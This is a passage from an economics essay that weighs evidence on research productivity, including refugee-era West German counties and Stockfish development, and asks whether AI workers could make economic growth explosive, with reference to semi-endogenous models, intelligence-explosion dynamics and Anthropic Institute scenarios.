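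Kremer's comparison of isolated regions avoided this problem because the sea kept ideas from spreading, but no modern economy is that isolated. So the events that could help estimate φ each happened only once: the large rise in the number of researchers, the fall in birth rates, and the slowdown after 2003. Historians can debate what caused each event, but they can't observe how it would have gone with a different number of researchers.

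Country data also introduce errors, because any mistake in the figures for output, schooling or wages carries over into TFP. For China, Erdil and colleagues compare an estimate of 3.6 percent TFP growth a year between 1978 and 2004 with another dataset in which it was close to zero. The two differ mainly in their estimates of China's output in 1978.

### Can theory decide instead?

If the data cannot show whether φ is 1 or somewhat less, economists can fall back on Jones's objection that fully endogenous models need exact parameter values. The idea production function shows how much a small departure from φ = 1 would matter. If research effort is constant and technology starts out growing at the rate g₀, then after t years it grows at

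g(t) = g₀ / [1 + (1−φ) × g₀ × t]

The growth rate is constant if φ is 1 and declines toward zero if φ is below 1. If φ is above 1, the denominator eventually reaches zero and technology becomes infinite.

Jones's objection is strong over thousands of years but weak over one century. Starting from 1.3 percent, growth after a hundred years would be 1.22 percent with a φ of 0.95 and 1.39 percent with a φ of 1.05. Even with a φ of 1.05, technology would become infinite only after about 1,500 years. A Schumpeterian model with φ near 1 would then be good enough for any forecast people care about. Only values well away from 1 have consequences soon. With a φ of 1.44, the highest estimate in the collection above, technology would become infinite in about 175 years.

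The economist Jakub Growiec showed that any model with permanent exponential growth depends on an exact assumption somewhere. Semi-endogenous models assume that population follows dL/dt = n × L, with a constant rate n above zero. This assumption is already failing, since world population growth has more than halved since the 1960s and is still falling. It replaces an assumption in fully endogenous models that nobody can check.

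A semi-endogenous model doesn't have to predict steady growth forever, and without population growth it predicts a slowdown. But its supporters can no longer claim as an advantage that it explains permanent growth from natural assumptions.

Defenders of Schumpeterian models have also tried to remove the need for exact parameter values. In *Robust endogenous growth*, Peretto (2018) built a version in which the model determines the number of firms and the size of each firm's market. The economy settles down to constant growth even when returns to the factor that drives growth are more than proportional, which would make growth explode in Romer's model. This result holds across a range of parameter values and from any starting point. Broadly, the entry of new firms absorbs the extra potential for growth, because a larger economy divides its research among more firms.

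In *Super-robust endogenous growth*, Massari and Peretto (2026) extended this to constant and decreasing returns and tested it. Their model reduces to one equation in which the change in an economy's growth rate depends on that rate and its square, and the squared term shows the returns to firms' knowledge. Using a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution, they found increasing returns, which is a reason not to treat φ below 1 as settled. But the semi-endogenous equation for dg/dt above also contains a squared growth rate, multiplied by −(1−φ), so the squared term can be interpreted in more than one way. Growth rates in countries that were catching up would also change for reasons unrelated to either model.

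Peretto's work refutes the claim that endogenous growth is possible only by coincidence, but it doesn't show that firms enter as the model requires. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in most of the products they studied, which is still hard to reconcile with models in which research on each product stays as effective as before. Theory therefore narrows the choice of model less than either side has claimed.

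### Eight million refugees

Evidence on φ could also come from places within a country, if some received many more people than others for reasons unrelated to their economic prospects. West Germany after the Second World War nearly meets this condition. Between 1945 and 1950, about 8 million ethnic Germans expelled from Eastern Europe arrived there, raising the population by almost 20 percent.

Peters (2022), in *Market Size and Spatial Growth*, used this episode to test whether more people make a place more productive. The American and British military governments decided where the refugees went, and sent them mainly where housing had survived the bombing, which was mostly in the countryside. Some counties took in hardly anyone, while the population of others almost doubled. Because refugees ended up in poorer and more agricultural counties, Peters adjusted for density, wartime destruction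 and the pre-war economy when comparing more than 500 counties. Before the war, counties that later took in more refugees had not been growing or industrialising faster than similar counties that took in fewer.

A county whose refugee share was 10 percentage points higher had about 13 percent more people in 1950. The share of its workforce in manufacturing was about 2.5 percentage points higher in 1961, and it gained more industrial plants. Income per person was no higher in 1950 but 5 to 7 percent higher by 1961. Peters's explanation is that a larger workforce attracts new firms with new products, and that existing products make it cheaper to create more.

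To measure that feedback, Peters fitted a model and estimated its parameter λ, which plays the role of φ, at 0.71. He could comfortably reject a value of 1, which would have meant lasting differences in growth between large and small places. In the long run, a 1 percent larger manufacturing workforce raises manufacturing productivity by about 0.86 percent, some 3.5 times the immediate effect. Technology multiplies only labour in his model, so the US estimate of 0.32 has to be converted to 0.48 before it can be compared with his 0.86.

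However, forecasters should not copy the 0.71 into the idea production function, because the long-run elasticity would carry over but the speed of adjustment would not. Firms in Peters's model enter until new products stop being profitable, so the number of products depends on last period's number raised to the power 0.71. Any gap from the long-run level then shrinks by 29 percent each period, and half of it is gone after two periods. With a φ of 0.71 in the idea production function and growth of 1.3 percent, closing half the gap would take over 180 years.

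### A dispute over income per head

In a comment on Peters's paper, Ciccone and Nimczik (2024) found that his figures for income "per capita" mix three measures. For 1935 and 1950, they are firms' sales divided by population. For 1957 to 1974, they are output divided by the population plus twice the net inflow of commuters, a statistic used only in Germany. From 1980, they are output per worker.

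The effect of refugees on output per head of population in 1961 is smaller and mostly not statistically significant. But Ciccone and Nimczik found a strong effect on output per *worker*, which is closer to what growth theory means by productivity. A refugee share 10 percentage points higher was associated with 6 to 8 percent higher output per worker. In a 2024 note on his data, Peters replied that he had always meant output per worker, and that using the new worker counts for 1961 left his results essentially unchanged. The two sides now agree that larger places became more productive.

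The dispute matters more for φ, because φ is identified by how the effect grows over time. Peters contrasted no effect in 1950 with a large one in 1961, but he measured income differently in the two years. Ciccone and Nimczik repeated the comparison using sales per head in both years, and the difference between 1950 and 1961 was significant at the 5 percent level in only one of twelve versions. Peters had also re-estimated his model without the 1950 income figures and obtained similar parameters. That supports his results, but the 0.71 then depends more on the model's structure and less on observed growth in the effect.

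As a further check, Peters used only the part of the refugee share explained by a county's distance from the expulsion regions. This check is fragile, because the estimated effect of refugees on income turned negative and insignificant when Ciccone and Nimczik let the effect of closeness to the East German border differ between Bavaria and the other states.

A comparison across the border between the French and American occupation zones provides stronger support. The French zone restricted the entry of refugees and the American zone admitted them, so places a few kilometres apart received very different numbers. In a research brief, Ciccone and Nimczik (2023) estimated that the arrival of refugees raised today's output per worker and income per head by about 13 percent and hourly wages by about 10 percent. Once they accounted for exposure to refugees, the differences across the former border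 disappeared.

These results are good evidence that population can cause higher productivity, which no national time series has established. They count against an exogenous model in which a place's size makes no difference. They are much less useful for choosing between semi-endogenous and Schumpeterian models. A larger population also raises the level of income in a Schumpeterian model if greater product variety is useful, and new products are the mechanism Peters proposes. Productivity may also rise because firms have more workers, customers and suppliers nearby, without anyone finding a new idea.

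Extrapolating from counties to the world is also uncertain. Peters points out that comparing counties understates the effect of population on the whole country if ideas spread between them, and overstates it if firms moved to where the refugees were. In his model, the national gain in income per head is about 8 percent by 1961 and 12 percent by 2000, after an initial loss of 3 percent. Comparing counties directly in 1980 gives only 3.6 percent, so most of the national figure comes from how the model treats trade and migration.

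### Research on a single product

Other studies examine innovation directly instead of inferring it from productivity. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn did so for American medicines in 2004. As the baby boomers aged, the markets for different kinds of drugs grew or shrank for reasons outside drug companies' control. More new drugs reached the market in categories where the number of likely buyers had risen. This supports one link in the growth models, that larger markets lead firms to put more effort into research. But it doesn't reveal φ, because a count of new drugs doesn't show whether earlier discoveries made them easier or harder to find.

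Software offers a closer view of the idea production function because developers record both their attempts and their results. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved continuously since 2013. Besiroglu explained the method in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. Volunteers submit proposed changes for testing, and the project adopts a change if the new version beats the old one consistently enough. The researchers measured research effort by the number of tests, and technology by the reduction in computing time needed to play at a given strength. When research effort grew twice as fast, technology grew slightly less than twice as fast, so the research elasticity is a little below 1, well above the estimates for the whole US economy.

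Chess avoids several problems of national data. The record is detailed, the research and the improvement belong to the same project, and nobody has to infer technology from wages and output. But the estimate of φ still depends on λ. An elasticity just below 1 puts φ just under 0 if λ is 1, and just under 0.5 if λ is 0.5. Deciding whose work to count is also hard. The largest single jump in Stockfish's efficiency came in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, a technique that other researchers had developed for other purposes. A count of Stockfish tests leaves out that earlier work, while a count of everyone working on neural networks would include much work that never helped a chess program.

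## What the models imply when AI can replace workers

The research elasticity is the only number from economic history that directly enters the forecast of explosive growth. The rest of the historical record matters as evidence for or against that number and the equation behind it.

### The condition for accelerating growth

Suppose AI systems can do every job that people do, including research. Firms can then add workers by buying computers and robots, so labour can once again be accumulated. As Davidson points out, this restores the feedback loop between ideas and output that falling birth rates broke.

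If K now stands for machines, buildings and AI workers together, output is

Y = A × K^β

The exponent β is the percentage by which output rises when K rises by 1 percent and technology stays the same. If doubling every physical input doubles output, β is 1. It is lower if production also needs something investment cannot increase, such as land. In that case, 1−β is the share of output that goes to the owners of this fixed input.

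Now let output rise by 1 percent, and assume the economy always invests the same shares of output in K and in research. K eventually becomes 1 percent larger, which raises output by β percent. Research effort also becomes 1 percent larger, which raises technology, and therefore output, by a percentage equal to the research elasticity. If these two effects add up to more than 1 percent, each round of growth is larger than the one before it. The condition for accelerating growth is therefore

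λ/(1−φ) + β > 1

If the sum is exactly 1, growth can continue at a constant rate, and if it is below 1, growth fades. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that with an elasticity of 0.32, β only has to exceed 0.68 for growth to accelerate. Growth would therefore accelerate even if 30 percent of output went to inputs that nobody can accumulate.

The same inequality determines whether population growth accelerated before 1800, except that land's share replaces 1−β. In farming economies that share may have been as high as a third, so an elasticity of 0.32 might not have been enough. If natural resources earn a tenth of output, as Roodman assumed, β is 0.9 and the condition holds easily. The forecast can therefore hold even if the model fails to explain growth before 1800. Good evidence that population growth accelerated in that period would still help forecasters, because it would show, without relying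 on modern research data, that the elasticity then exceeded land's share.

| Research elasticity | β must exceed | Historical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | A little below the lowest estimates from national data, which run from 0.13 to 0.18. Population growth could not have accelerated before 1800 if land's share was above 0.1. |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | US productivity and research spending since the 1930s. Herzer's count of US researchers gives 0.37, and most corrections to the spending data give 0.28 to 0.53. |
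| 1 | 0 | Higher values, 1.5 and 2, appear in Jones's simulation of the Industrial Revolution and Kremer's fit to world population. In the US since the 1930s, real research effort would have had to grow only about 0.85 percent a year. |

The result also depends on technology multiplying total output. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a less favorable case, in which ideas and physical inputs have to grow in fixed proportion. If β is 1, the elasticity then has to exceed one half for the result to hold, so 0.32 is too low.

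### How fast growth would accelerate

An economy can meet this condition and still take centuries to reach explosive growth. In the proof that Erdil and Besiroglu give, the growth rate of output, g, rises at least in proportion to output raised to a power h. With r for the research elasticity,

h = (r + β − 1) / (1/(1−φ) + β)

If r is 0.32 and both λ and β are 1, h is 0.24, so a tenfold rise in output makes growth only about 1.7 times as fast. When g is proportional to Y^h, it changes at the rate dg/dt = h × g², and the time it takes to rise from g₁ to g₂ is

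(1/h) × (1/g₁ − 1/g₂)

The table applies this formula with λ and β at 1, for an economy in which technology and capital are already accelerating together.

| Research elasticity | h | Years for growth to rise from 3 to 30 percent | Years from 10 to 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 330 | 73 |
| 0.32 | 0.24 | 124 | 28 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 60 | 13 |

With an elasticity of 0.32 and a β of 0.9, growth takes about 170 years to rise from 3 to 30 percent. With a β of 0.7, just above the threshold, it takes about 1,500 years. The speed also depends on the values of λ and φ that produce the elasticity. The low λ and high φ in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix give an elasticity of 1, but growth accelerates more slowly than with an elasticity of 0.32 and no duplication of research.

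If growth starts from today's rate of about 3 percent, the feedback between ideas and output is probably too weak to make growth explosive this century. Growth would first have to jump to a much higher rate, and that jump depends mainly on how cheaply firms can build AI workers.

### Growth without any new technology

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the jump with an exogenous growth model in which technology does not improve at all. Output is

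Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here K is ordinary capital and L is the number of workers, who are now AI systems that cost c dollars each to build. Every year the economy saves a fraction s of its output and adds it to its total stock of capital and AI workers, W. It grows fastest if 70 percent of that stock is AI workers and 30 percent is ordinary capital. Putting K = 0.3W and L = 0.7W/c into the production function gives

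Y = 0.54 × A × W / c^0.7

Growth is the yearly addition to the stock divided by the stock itself, or sY/W:

g = 0.54 × s × A / c^0.7

The value of A comes from the US economy in 2019, when about 180 million workers and 70 trillion dollars of capital produced 20 trillion dollars of output. That makes A about 2,337, so growth is roughly 1,260 × s / c^0.7.

To estimate the cost of an AI worker, they use researcher Joe Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. They estimate that each dollar of computing hardware performs 2 × 10^18 operations a year, so enough hardware to match a brain costs about 15,000 dollars. If the economy saves a fifth of its output, growth is 1,260 × 0.2 / 838, or 30 percent a year.

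Their own chip prices imply a higher cost, however. They start from Nvidia's H100, which cost about 30,000 dollars in 2023 and performs 4 × 10^15 operations a second. At 40 percent utilisation it does the work of 1.6 brains, so an AI worker costs about 18,800 dollars. Including the 30,000 dollars per chip that they allow for three years of electricity doubles this to 37,500.

The price of computing has probably fallen since 2023. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a trend in which it halves every two and a half years. If that trend has continued, computing in late 2026 costs less than half as much as it did in 2023.

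Chip wear matters even more than the price of computing. The calculation ignores wear, although its price for computing assumes that a chip lasts three years. In the last column of the table, a third of the chips wear out each year, and the economy can shift investment toward ordinary capital if that makes it grow faster. All rows assume the economy saves a fifth of its output.

| Basis of the cost | Cost of an AI worker | Growth without wear | Growth if chips last three years |
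|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | $15,000 | 30% | 12% |
| 2023 chip price | $18,800 | 26% | 8% |
| 2023 chip price and electricity | $37,500 | 16% | 2% |
| Chip price on trend to late 2026 | $8,200 | 46% | 26% |
| Chip price and electricity on trend to late 2026 | $16,300 | 29% | 11% |

The most complete estimate, in the last row, is growth of 11 percent a year, well short of explosive. Saving 40 percent of output would raise growth to about 36 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that wear could require doubling the savings rate, and note that some East Asian countries have saved that much.

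The brain estimate adds more uncertainty than the chip price. Carlsmith's higher estimate, 10^16 operations a second, makes each AI worker ten times as expensive and cuts growth without wear by 80 percent. The cost also excludes robots, and a single industrial robot for a task such as spot welding cost around 100,000 dollars. But software may come to need less computation than a brain, and each halving of the cost raises growth without wear by about 60 percent.

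Adding workers without new technology could mean making more of the same things, as when a population doubles and income per person stays the same. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot speed up research, but they reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply its output many times without new inventions. This is a good answer for a few decades of fast growth, but not for growth that continues indefinitely.

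A forecaster who rejects semi-endogenous theory can therefore still forecast the jump, because it comes from building workers, not from finding ideas. If technology also improves at 1.3 percent a year for reasons outside the model, growth before depreciation keeps rising but takes more than fifty years to double. The jump also occurs in a Schumpeterian model. Whether technology then improves faster depends on whether AI workers multiply product lines as human workers are supposed to. If they do, research intensity and technology growth both stay the same.

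Without semi-endogenous theory, a forecaster can no longer predict the acceleration that would follow the jump. With an elasticity of 0.32, that acceleration takes growth from 10 to 30 percent in a little under thirty years. So there is still a good case for growth several times faster than today's if AI workers are cheap, but a much weaker case for growth above 30 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu, who consider both arguments, think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work.

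### When some tasks stay manual

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models an economy in which machines do the tasks that AI can automate and people do the rest. Output needs every task, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another. As machines become abundant, the tasks that people still do limit output, an effect named after the economist William Baumol.

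Let m be the share of tasks that stay manual and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another and is below 1 here. Even with unlimited machines, automation can then multiply output by at most

m^(−1/(1−σ))

Output can rise 100-fold if a tenth of tasks stay manual and σ is one half, but only eightfold if a quarter stay manual and σ is one third.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula to argue for explosive growth. At 30 percent a year, a 100-fold rise would take almost 18 years and an eightfold rise about eight. Growth could therefore be explosive for a time without complete automation, and the argument doesn't need a theory of ideas. But the formula assumes unlimited machines for the automated tasks, and they estimate that the computing hardware in existence when they wrote could run at most about 100 million simulated workers.

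If automation is gradual, growth can stay ordinary even when nearly all tasks are automated. Aghion and colleagues assume that a constant fraction of the remaining manual tasks becomes automated each year. People then work on fewer and fewer tasks, and output per person eventually grows at that fraction divided by 1−σ. With σ at one half, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year produces growth of 2 percent, about the usual American rate. In their simulation, automation approaches 100 percent while capital's share of income settles at around a third. An economy's past growth rate therefore does not show how close it is to full automation.

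Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. If AI takes over some research tasks and then no more, technology reaches a higher level but its long-run growth rate stays the same, as long as φ is below 1. If automation continues, it has the same effect as a growing number of researchers. This holds only while research machines stay plentiful relative to researchers, which they expect, for example, when φ is above 0.

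Fully automating research can make output infinite in a finite time, but this again depends on φ. The example that Aghion and colleagues give assumes that people make all goods using ideas and no machines, and that researchers do not duplicate each other's work. Growth then explodes if φ is above 0. This matches the earlier condition, which requires a research elasticity above 1 when β is 0. In a more realistic economy, where a third of output goes to the owners of machines, β is one third and the elasticity has to exceed 0.67.

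The US estimate of 0.32 fails both tests. Automating research alone would speed up technological progress for a while, but the economy would not keep accelerating unless AI also replaced workers in most other jobs.

### The same equation applied to AI research

Several papers from 2026 apply the idea production function to a single field, the software that runs AI. Technology A becomes the efficiency of that software, or how much work it does with a given amount of computing power. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how this creates a feedback loop. The amount of AI labour available for research is computing power, C, multiplied by efficiency, A. Using this as research effort in the idea production function gives

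dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(φ+λ)

If nobody adds computing power, β is 0 in the earlier condition, so progress accelerates when φ + λ is above 1, or equivalently when the research elasticity is above 1. An elasticity of 0.32 would rule out this acceleration, but estimates for software are much higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

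Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. It is the growth rate of AI models' efficiency at fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, divided by the growth rate of leading AI companies' staff, about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022.

In this model, which also uses the task framework of Aghion and colleagues, an explosion requires both an elasticity above 1 and AI becoming able to do new research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human tasks don't limit progress. Tadepalli estimates this speed from the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI models can complete with a 50 percent success rate. That length has been growing much faster than the second condition requires, though the uncertainty is large. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. The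 rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar elasticity, about 1, by assuming that efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, makes research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9 percent, based on reports from Anthropic engineers that productivity rose fourfold while the company's models gained 16 points. The researchers think fourfold is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is increasing.

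The gap between 9 and 15 percent depends on the estimate of efficiency progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, the elasticity is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7 percent, so their current estimate of 9 percent would be enough.

Ord points out that each improvement takes time to design, train and put to use. If that time cannot fall below some minimum, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite at a finite date, however much each new system improves on the last. These models can produce infinite growth at a finite date partly because they treat improvement as continuous.

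The φ in this work comes from a few years of software data, not from economic history. That history gives the equation some general support, but it neither confirms nor refutes an elasticity near 1 for AI software. Like the national estimates, the software estimates cannot show that research caused the progress. Efficiency may have improved partly because companies were training larger models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic gains appear mainly at large scale. If so, the elasticity would be lower when computing power is fixed, which is the case these models consider.

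Faster progress in AI software would not necessarily speed up economic growth either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from the broader abilities that raise economic output, and show that progress in the narrow ones could accelerate alone. For world output to grow explosively, AI would still have to do most other work, and do it cheaply enough for firms to build AI workers in very large numbers.

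## Whether the models still apply in an economy with AI

US research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early twenty-first century. If an economy grew 30 percent a year and kept spending the same share of output on research, its research effort would rise by that factor in 12 years. There is a precedent for an increase of that size, but not for one that fast.

The idea production function makes little allowance for speed. With λ = 1 and φ below 1, solving it for technology gives

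A^(1−φ) = A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ) × δ × (total research since year 0)

where A₀ is technology in year 0. Technology depends only on how much research people have done, however quickly they did it, so a million researchers achieve in one year what 100,000 achieve in ten. With λ = 0.5, the million achieve about a third as much. Even then, nothing in the equation represents a drug trial that takes five years or a crop that grows once a year. Such delays would hardly show in the historical data, because research effort grew only about 4 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge the general problem, warning that their forecast takes growth models "beyond their empirically validated domains".

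### The case for using them anyway

Davidson argues that AI that can replace people in production and research would restore the loop between output and ideas that falling birth rates broke. Growth accelerated the first time this loop operated, so Davidson expects by default that it would accelerate again.

Growth has also changed this much before. In Roodman's data, annual growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent in 5000 BC, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. An economist in 1400 who dismissed 3 percent growth because nobody had ever seen it would have been wrong. The evidence for the earlier tenfold increase relies on very poor population figures, but the later one is well documented. The later increase supports the claim that growth can change tenfold more strongly than the claim that the semi-endogenous equation explains why, since Jones's simulation of the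 Industrial Revolution needed an elasticity far above 0.32.

Davidson also makes an argument from ignorance that doesn't depend on any growth model. Someone who trusts no explanation of past accelerations in growth has no grounds for ruling out another acceleration, and 120 years of steady growth are too few to settle whether one will happen. Davidson gives more weight to the steady trend when forecasting the near future, and more to the longer record of acceleration when forecasting the distant future.

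Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at about 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. He also considers stagnation highly plausible, because without such AI, semi-endogenous models predict that growth will slow as population growth declines.

Economists have been more sceptical. In the survey that Davidson cites, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. But they saw growth rates only for the twentieth century, were not asked about explosive growth, and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Their answers are good evidence of what economists expect if the recent past continues, but weaker evidence about an economy with AI workers.

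### How AI workers differ from additional people

A person takes about two decades to raise and train, while a firm can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the hardware to run it. Copying speeds up the loop but weakens the comparison with population. Kremer assumed that each additional person has the same chance of inventing something. A thousand copies of one AI system start with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they may duplicate each other's work more than a thousand people would. In that case λ would be lower for AI research than for human research.

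Many copies of an AI may also be unable to do what one better researcher can. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation treats a better researcher as equivalent to some number of weaker ones, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do.

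The limit that manual tasks place on output then applies to research too. Tadepalli sets σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.61 for AI research. With a fixed number of human researchers, unlimited AI copies could multiply research output by at most about six if AI can do half the tasks, and by about 370 if it can do 90 percent. If the same σ applies to research in general, a sixfold increase in research output, with an elasticity of 0.32, would eventually raise technology by about 77 percent, which is a large gain but would not sustain an acceleration.

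The workforce would also grow for a different reason. Under Malthusian conditions, more food led to more people because people had children. Firms will build AI workers only if they expect to sell what those workers produce for more than the workers cost. The record before 1800 therefore doesn't test whether more output would lead to more AI workers. Modern investment provides a partial test, because rich economies have long reinvested around a fifth of their output, but mostly in machines that people operate.

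AI workers also don't buy consumer goods. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a critique of Davidson and of Erdil and Besiroglu from a US technology-policy think tank, argues that growth needs people to consume what the economy makes. If the owners of capital spent all their income on building more capital, production would grow faster than consumption and profits would collapse.

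This objection is weaker over the long run than it first appears. New factories and computers count towards GDP, and the Foundation itself treats a shortage of demand as a temporary problem that monetary and fiscal policy can correct. Governments could also use taxes to fund transfers to people who lose their wages. But they would have to choose to do so, whereas the growth models assume that the economy sells everything it can produce.

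### Sensitivity to parameter values

The Foundation mainly objects that explosive growth depends on a fragile assumption. In the simplest model in which capital alone drives growth, output is proportional to capital raised to a power. If that power is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, but if it is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time.

Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is less fragile, because better technology can make up for diminishing returns to capital. Moving β from just below their threshold of 0.68 to just above it turns fading growth into accelerating growth, but both changes are so slow that nobody would notice the difference within a century. The speed of the acceleration depends heavily on β, so a forecast that correctly predicts acceleration can still be useless for dating it.

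The Foundation also expects the elasticity of 0.32 to fall towards zero unless a major breakthrough occurs, citing the sharp drop in research productivity. This partly double-counts the drop, because Bloom and colleagues derived the 0.32 from it. A constant elasticity already implies that each further gain takes more research. Still, no data show that the elasticity would remain constant if research effort rose another hundredfold. If a tenth of output goes to the owners of natural resources, growth would keep accelerating until the elasticity fell to just above 0.1.

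A further objection, from the Foundation, is that increasing returns in one firm or city need not exist in the whole economy. A pizzeria that grows can spend more on improving its pizza, but eventually customers want hamburgers, and ideas for pizza don't necessarily improve hamburgers. Schumpeterian models rest on this reasoning, which is persuasive if AI workers start new product lines as readily as people do. But the Foundation goes too far in saying that the evidence does not support a link from larger populations to higher income per person, since West German counties that took in more refugees after World War II became more productive.

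One of the Foundation's own facts may support the forecasters' case. Migrants from poor countries close at least 40 percent of the wage gap with native-born Americans as soon as they reach the United States. The Foundation infers that technology and institutions, not the supply of skilled workers, make countries rich. If so, AI workers added to a rich economy would benefit from the same technology and institutions as migrants do. The inference is a stronger objection to the idea that extra workers would keep *improving* technology.

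The Foundation's own forecast follows Philippon's finding that TFP grows by a constant amount each year, and that this amount occasionally rises after a major technology such as electricity. The Foundation expects AI to bring another such rise, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30 percent. Philippon estimates that the yearly gain in US TFP more than tripled around 1933. If AI had the same effect, TFP growth of 1 percent would rise to a little over 3 percent, enough for income per person to grow almost 5 percent a year once investment caught up. Growth would then slowly decline.

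### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how AI might affect the US economy by 2030, but attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Charles Jones, whose work supplies much of the case for semi-endogenous growth, and his colleagues wrote it for the Anthropic Institute. The Institute belongs to Anthropic, which develops and sells AI models and has a commercial interest in people expecting AI to be valuable, though the researchers state that the views are their own.

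Their model divides jobs into cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, and all others. AI affects only the cognitive occupations, where it makes workers more productive in some tasks and replaces them in others. The researchers choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it and how much it helps, then use the model to calculate the effects on output, wages and employment.

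| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assumptions* | | | | |
| Share of all labour tasks that AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all labour tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
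| *Results* | | | | |
| GDP above the path without AI | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of ideas above the path without AI | 0 | 0.07% | 0.20% | 0.61% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The model includes the semi-endogenous idea production function and measures research effort as research spending, in units of goods. Korinek and colleagues set λ to 1 and derive φ from Bloom and colleagues' estimate that 1−φ is 3.1. They multiply 3.1 by labour's 60 percent share of income, because technology in their model multiplies labour alone. They then add 1, because researchers' pay rises with technology, so a given budget hires fewer of them. This gives a 1−φ of 2.86 and a research elasticity of 0.35, or 0.21 when technology means TFP.

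This equation contributes almost nothing to the extreme scenario. A 0.61 percent larger stock of ideas raises GDP by slightly less than 0.6 percent, about a fiftieth of the total gain. Faster discovery accounts for about a third of a point of the 13.4 percentage points that AI adds to yearly growth. Nearly all the rest comes from the assumed automation and the additional capital it attracts, which makes the capital stock 56 percent larger than without AI.

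Assumptions about capital matter far more than those about ideas. In the main version, investors supply 3 percent more capital for each 1 percent rise in what capital earns before depreciation. Korinek and colleagues concede that five years of saving at historical rates would provide less than this, but argue that the world market can finance computing hardware quickly. If investors supply only 1 percent more, the extreme scenario's GDP gain falls from 32 to 21 percent. If they would supply any amount without a higher return, the gain rises to 43 percent.

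The model assumes that research remains the same share of GDP as it would without AI, so a 32 percent gain in GDP increases research by 32 percent. If AI instead increased research tenfold, growth in the stock of ideas would initially rise from 1.67 to almost 17 percent a year under the same equation. The small contribution of ideas is therefore not evidence that AI will barely speed up research. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate a likely lower bound. In their model, new ideas do not help automate further tasks, and any gains from AI improving itself are included only in the assumed productivity of AI.

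The conversion of φ may also not hold in an economy with AI. Adding 1 makes sense while most research spending goes to paying people. If AI systems did the research and their cost did not rise with wages, 1−φ would be 1.86 and the elasticity 0.54. That would raise the long-run gain from more research by half, but would make little difference by 2030.

The extreme scenario therefore doesn't test semi-endogenous theory. A forecaster could replace the idea equation with a constant trend and still get growth of about 15 percent. The 15.4 percent figure also isn't a new permanent growth rate, because it comes from a period when AI is spreading rapidly through cognitive work. The researchers stop at 2030, largely because they leave out robots and physical tasks.

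Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out another omission, which Korinek and colleagues also acknowledge. The model calculates what the economy could supply but not whether people can afford to buy it. With almost 12 percent unemployment in the extreme scenario, a fall in spending could make growth much lower for a time, even if governments eventually reversed the fall.

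### Tasks that remain weak links

The parameter σ measures how easily one task can replace another. A lower σ means the remaining human tasks limit output more tightly. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5. They report that Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in a 2026 paper, assume an even lower value, based on evidence about how easily capital replaces labour.

The equations behind the extreme scenario show how tight it can be. AI does 30 percent of labour tasks there and makes them 2.2 times as productive, which raises TFP by 13 percent. If AI did those tasks at no cost whatever, TFP would rise by 49 percent. With a σ of 0.25 the gain would be only 30 percent. If AI did *all* cognitive work for free, TFP would still be no more than 2.6 times as high with a σ of 0.5, or 1.9 times with a σ of 0.25. (These figures hold the prices of labour and capital at their levels without AI.)

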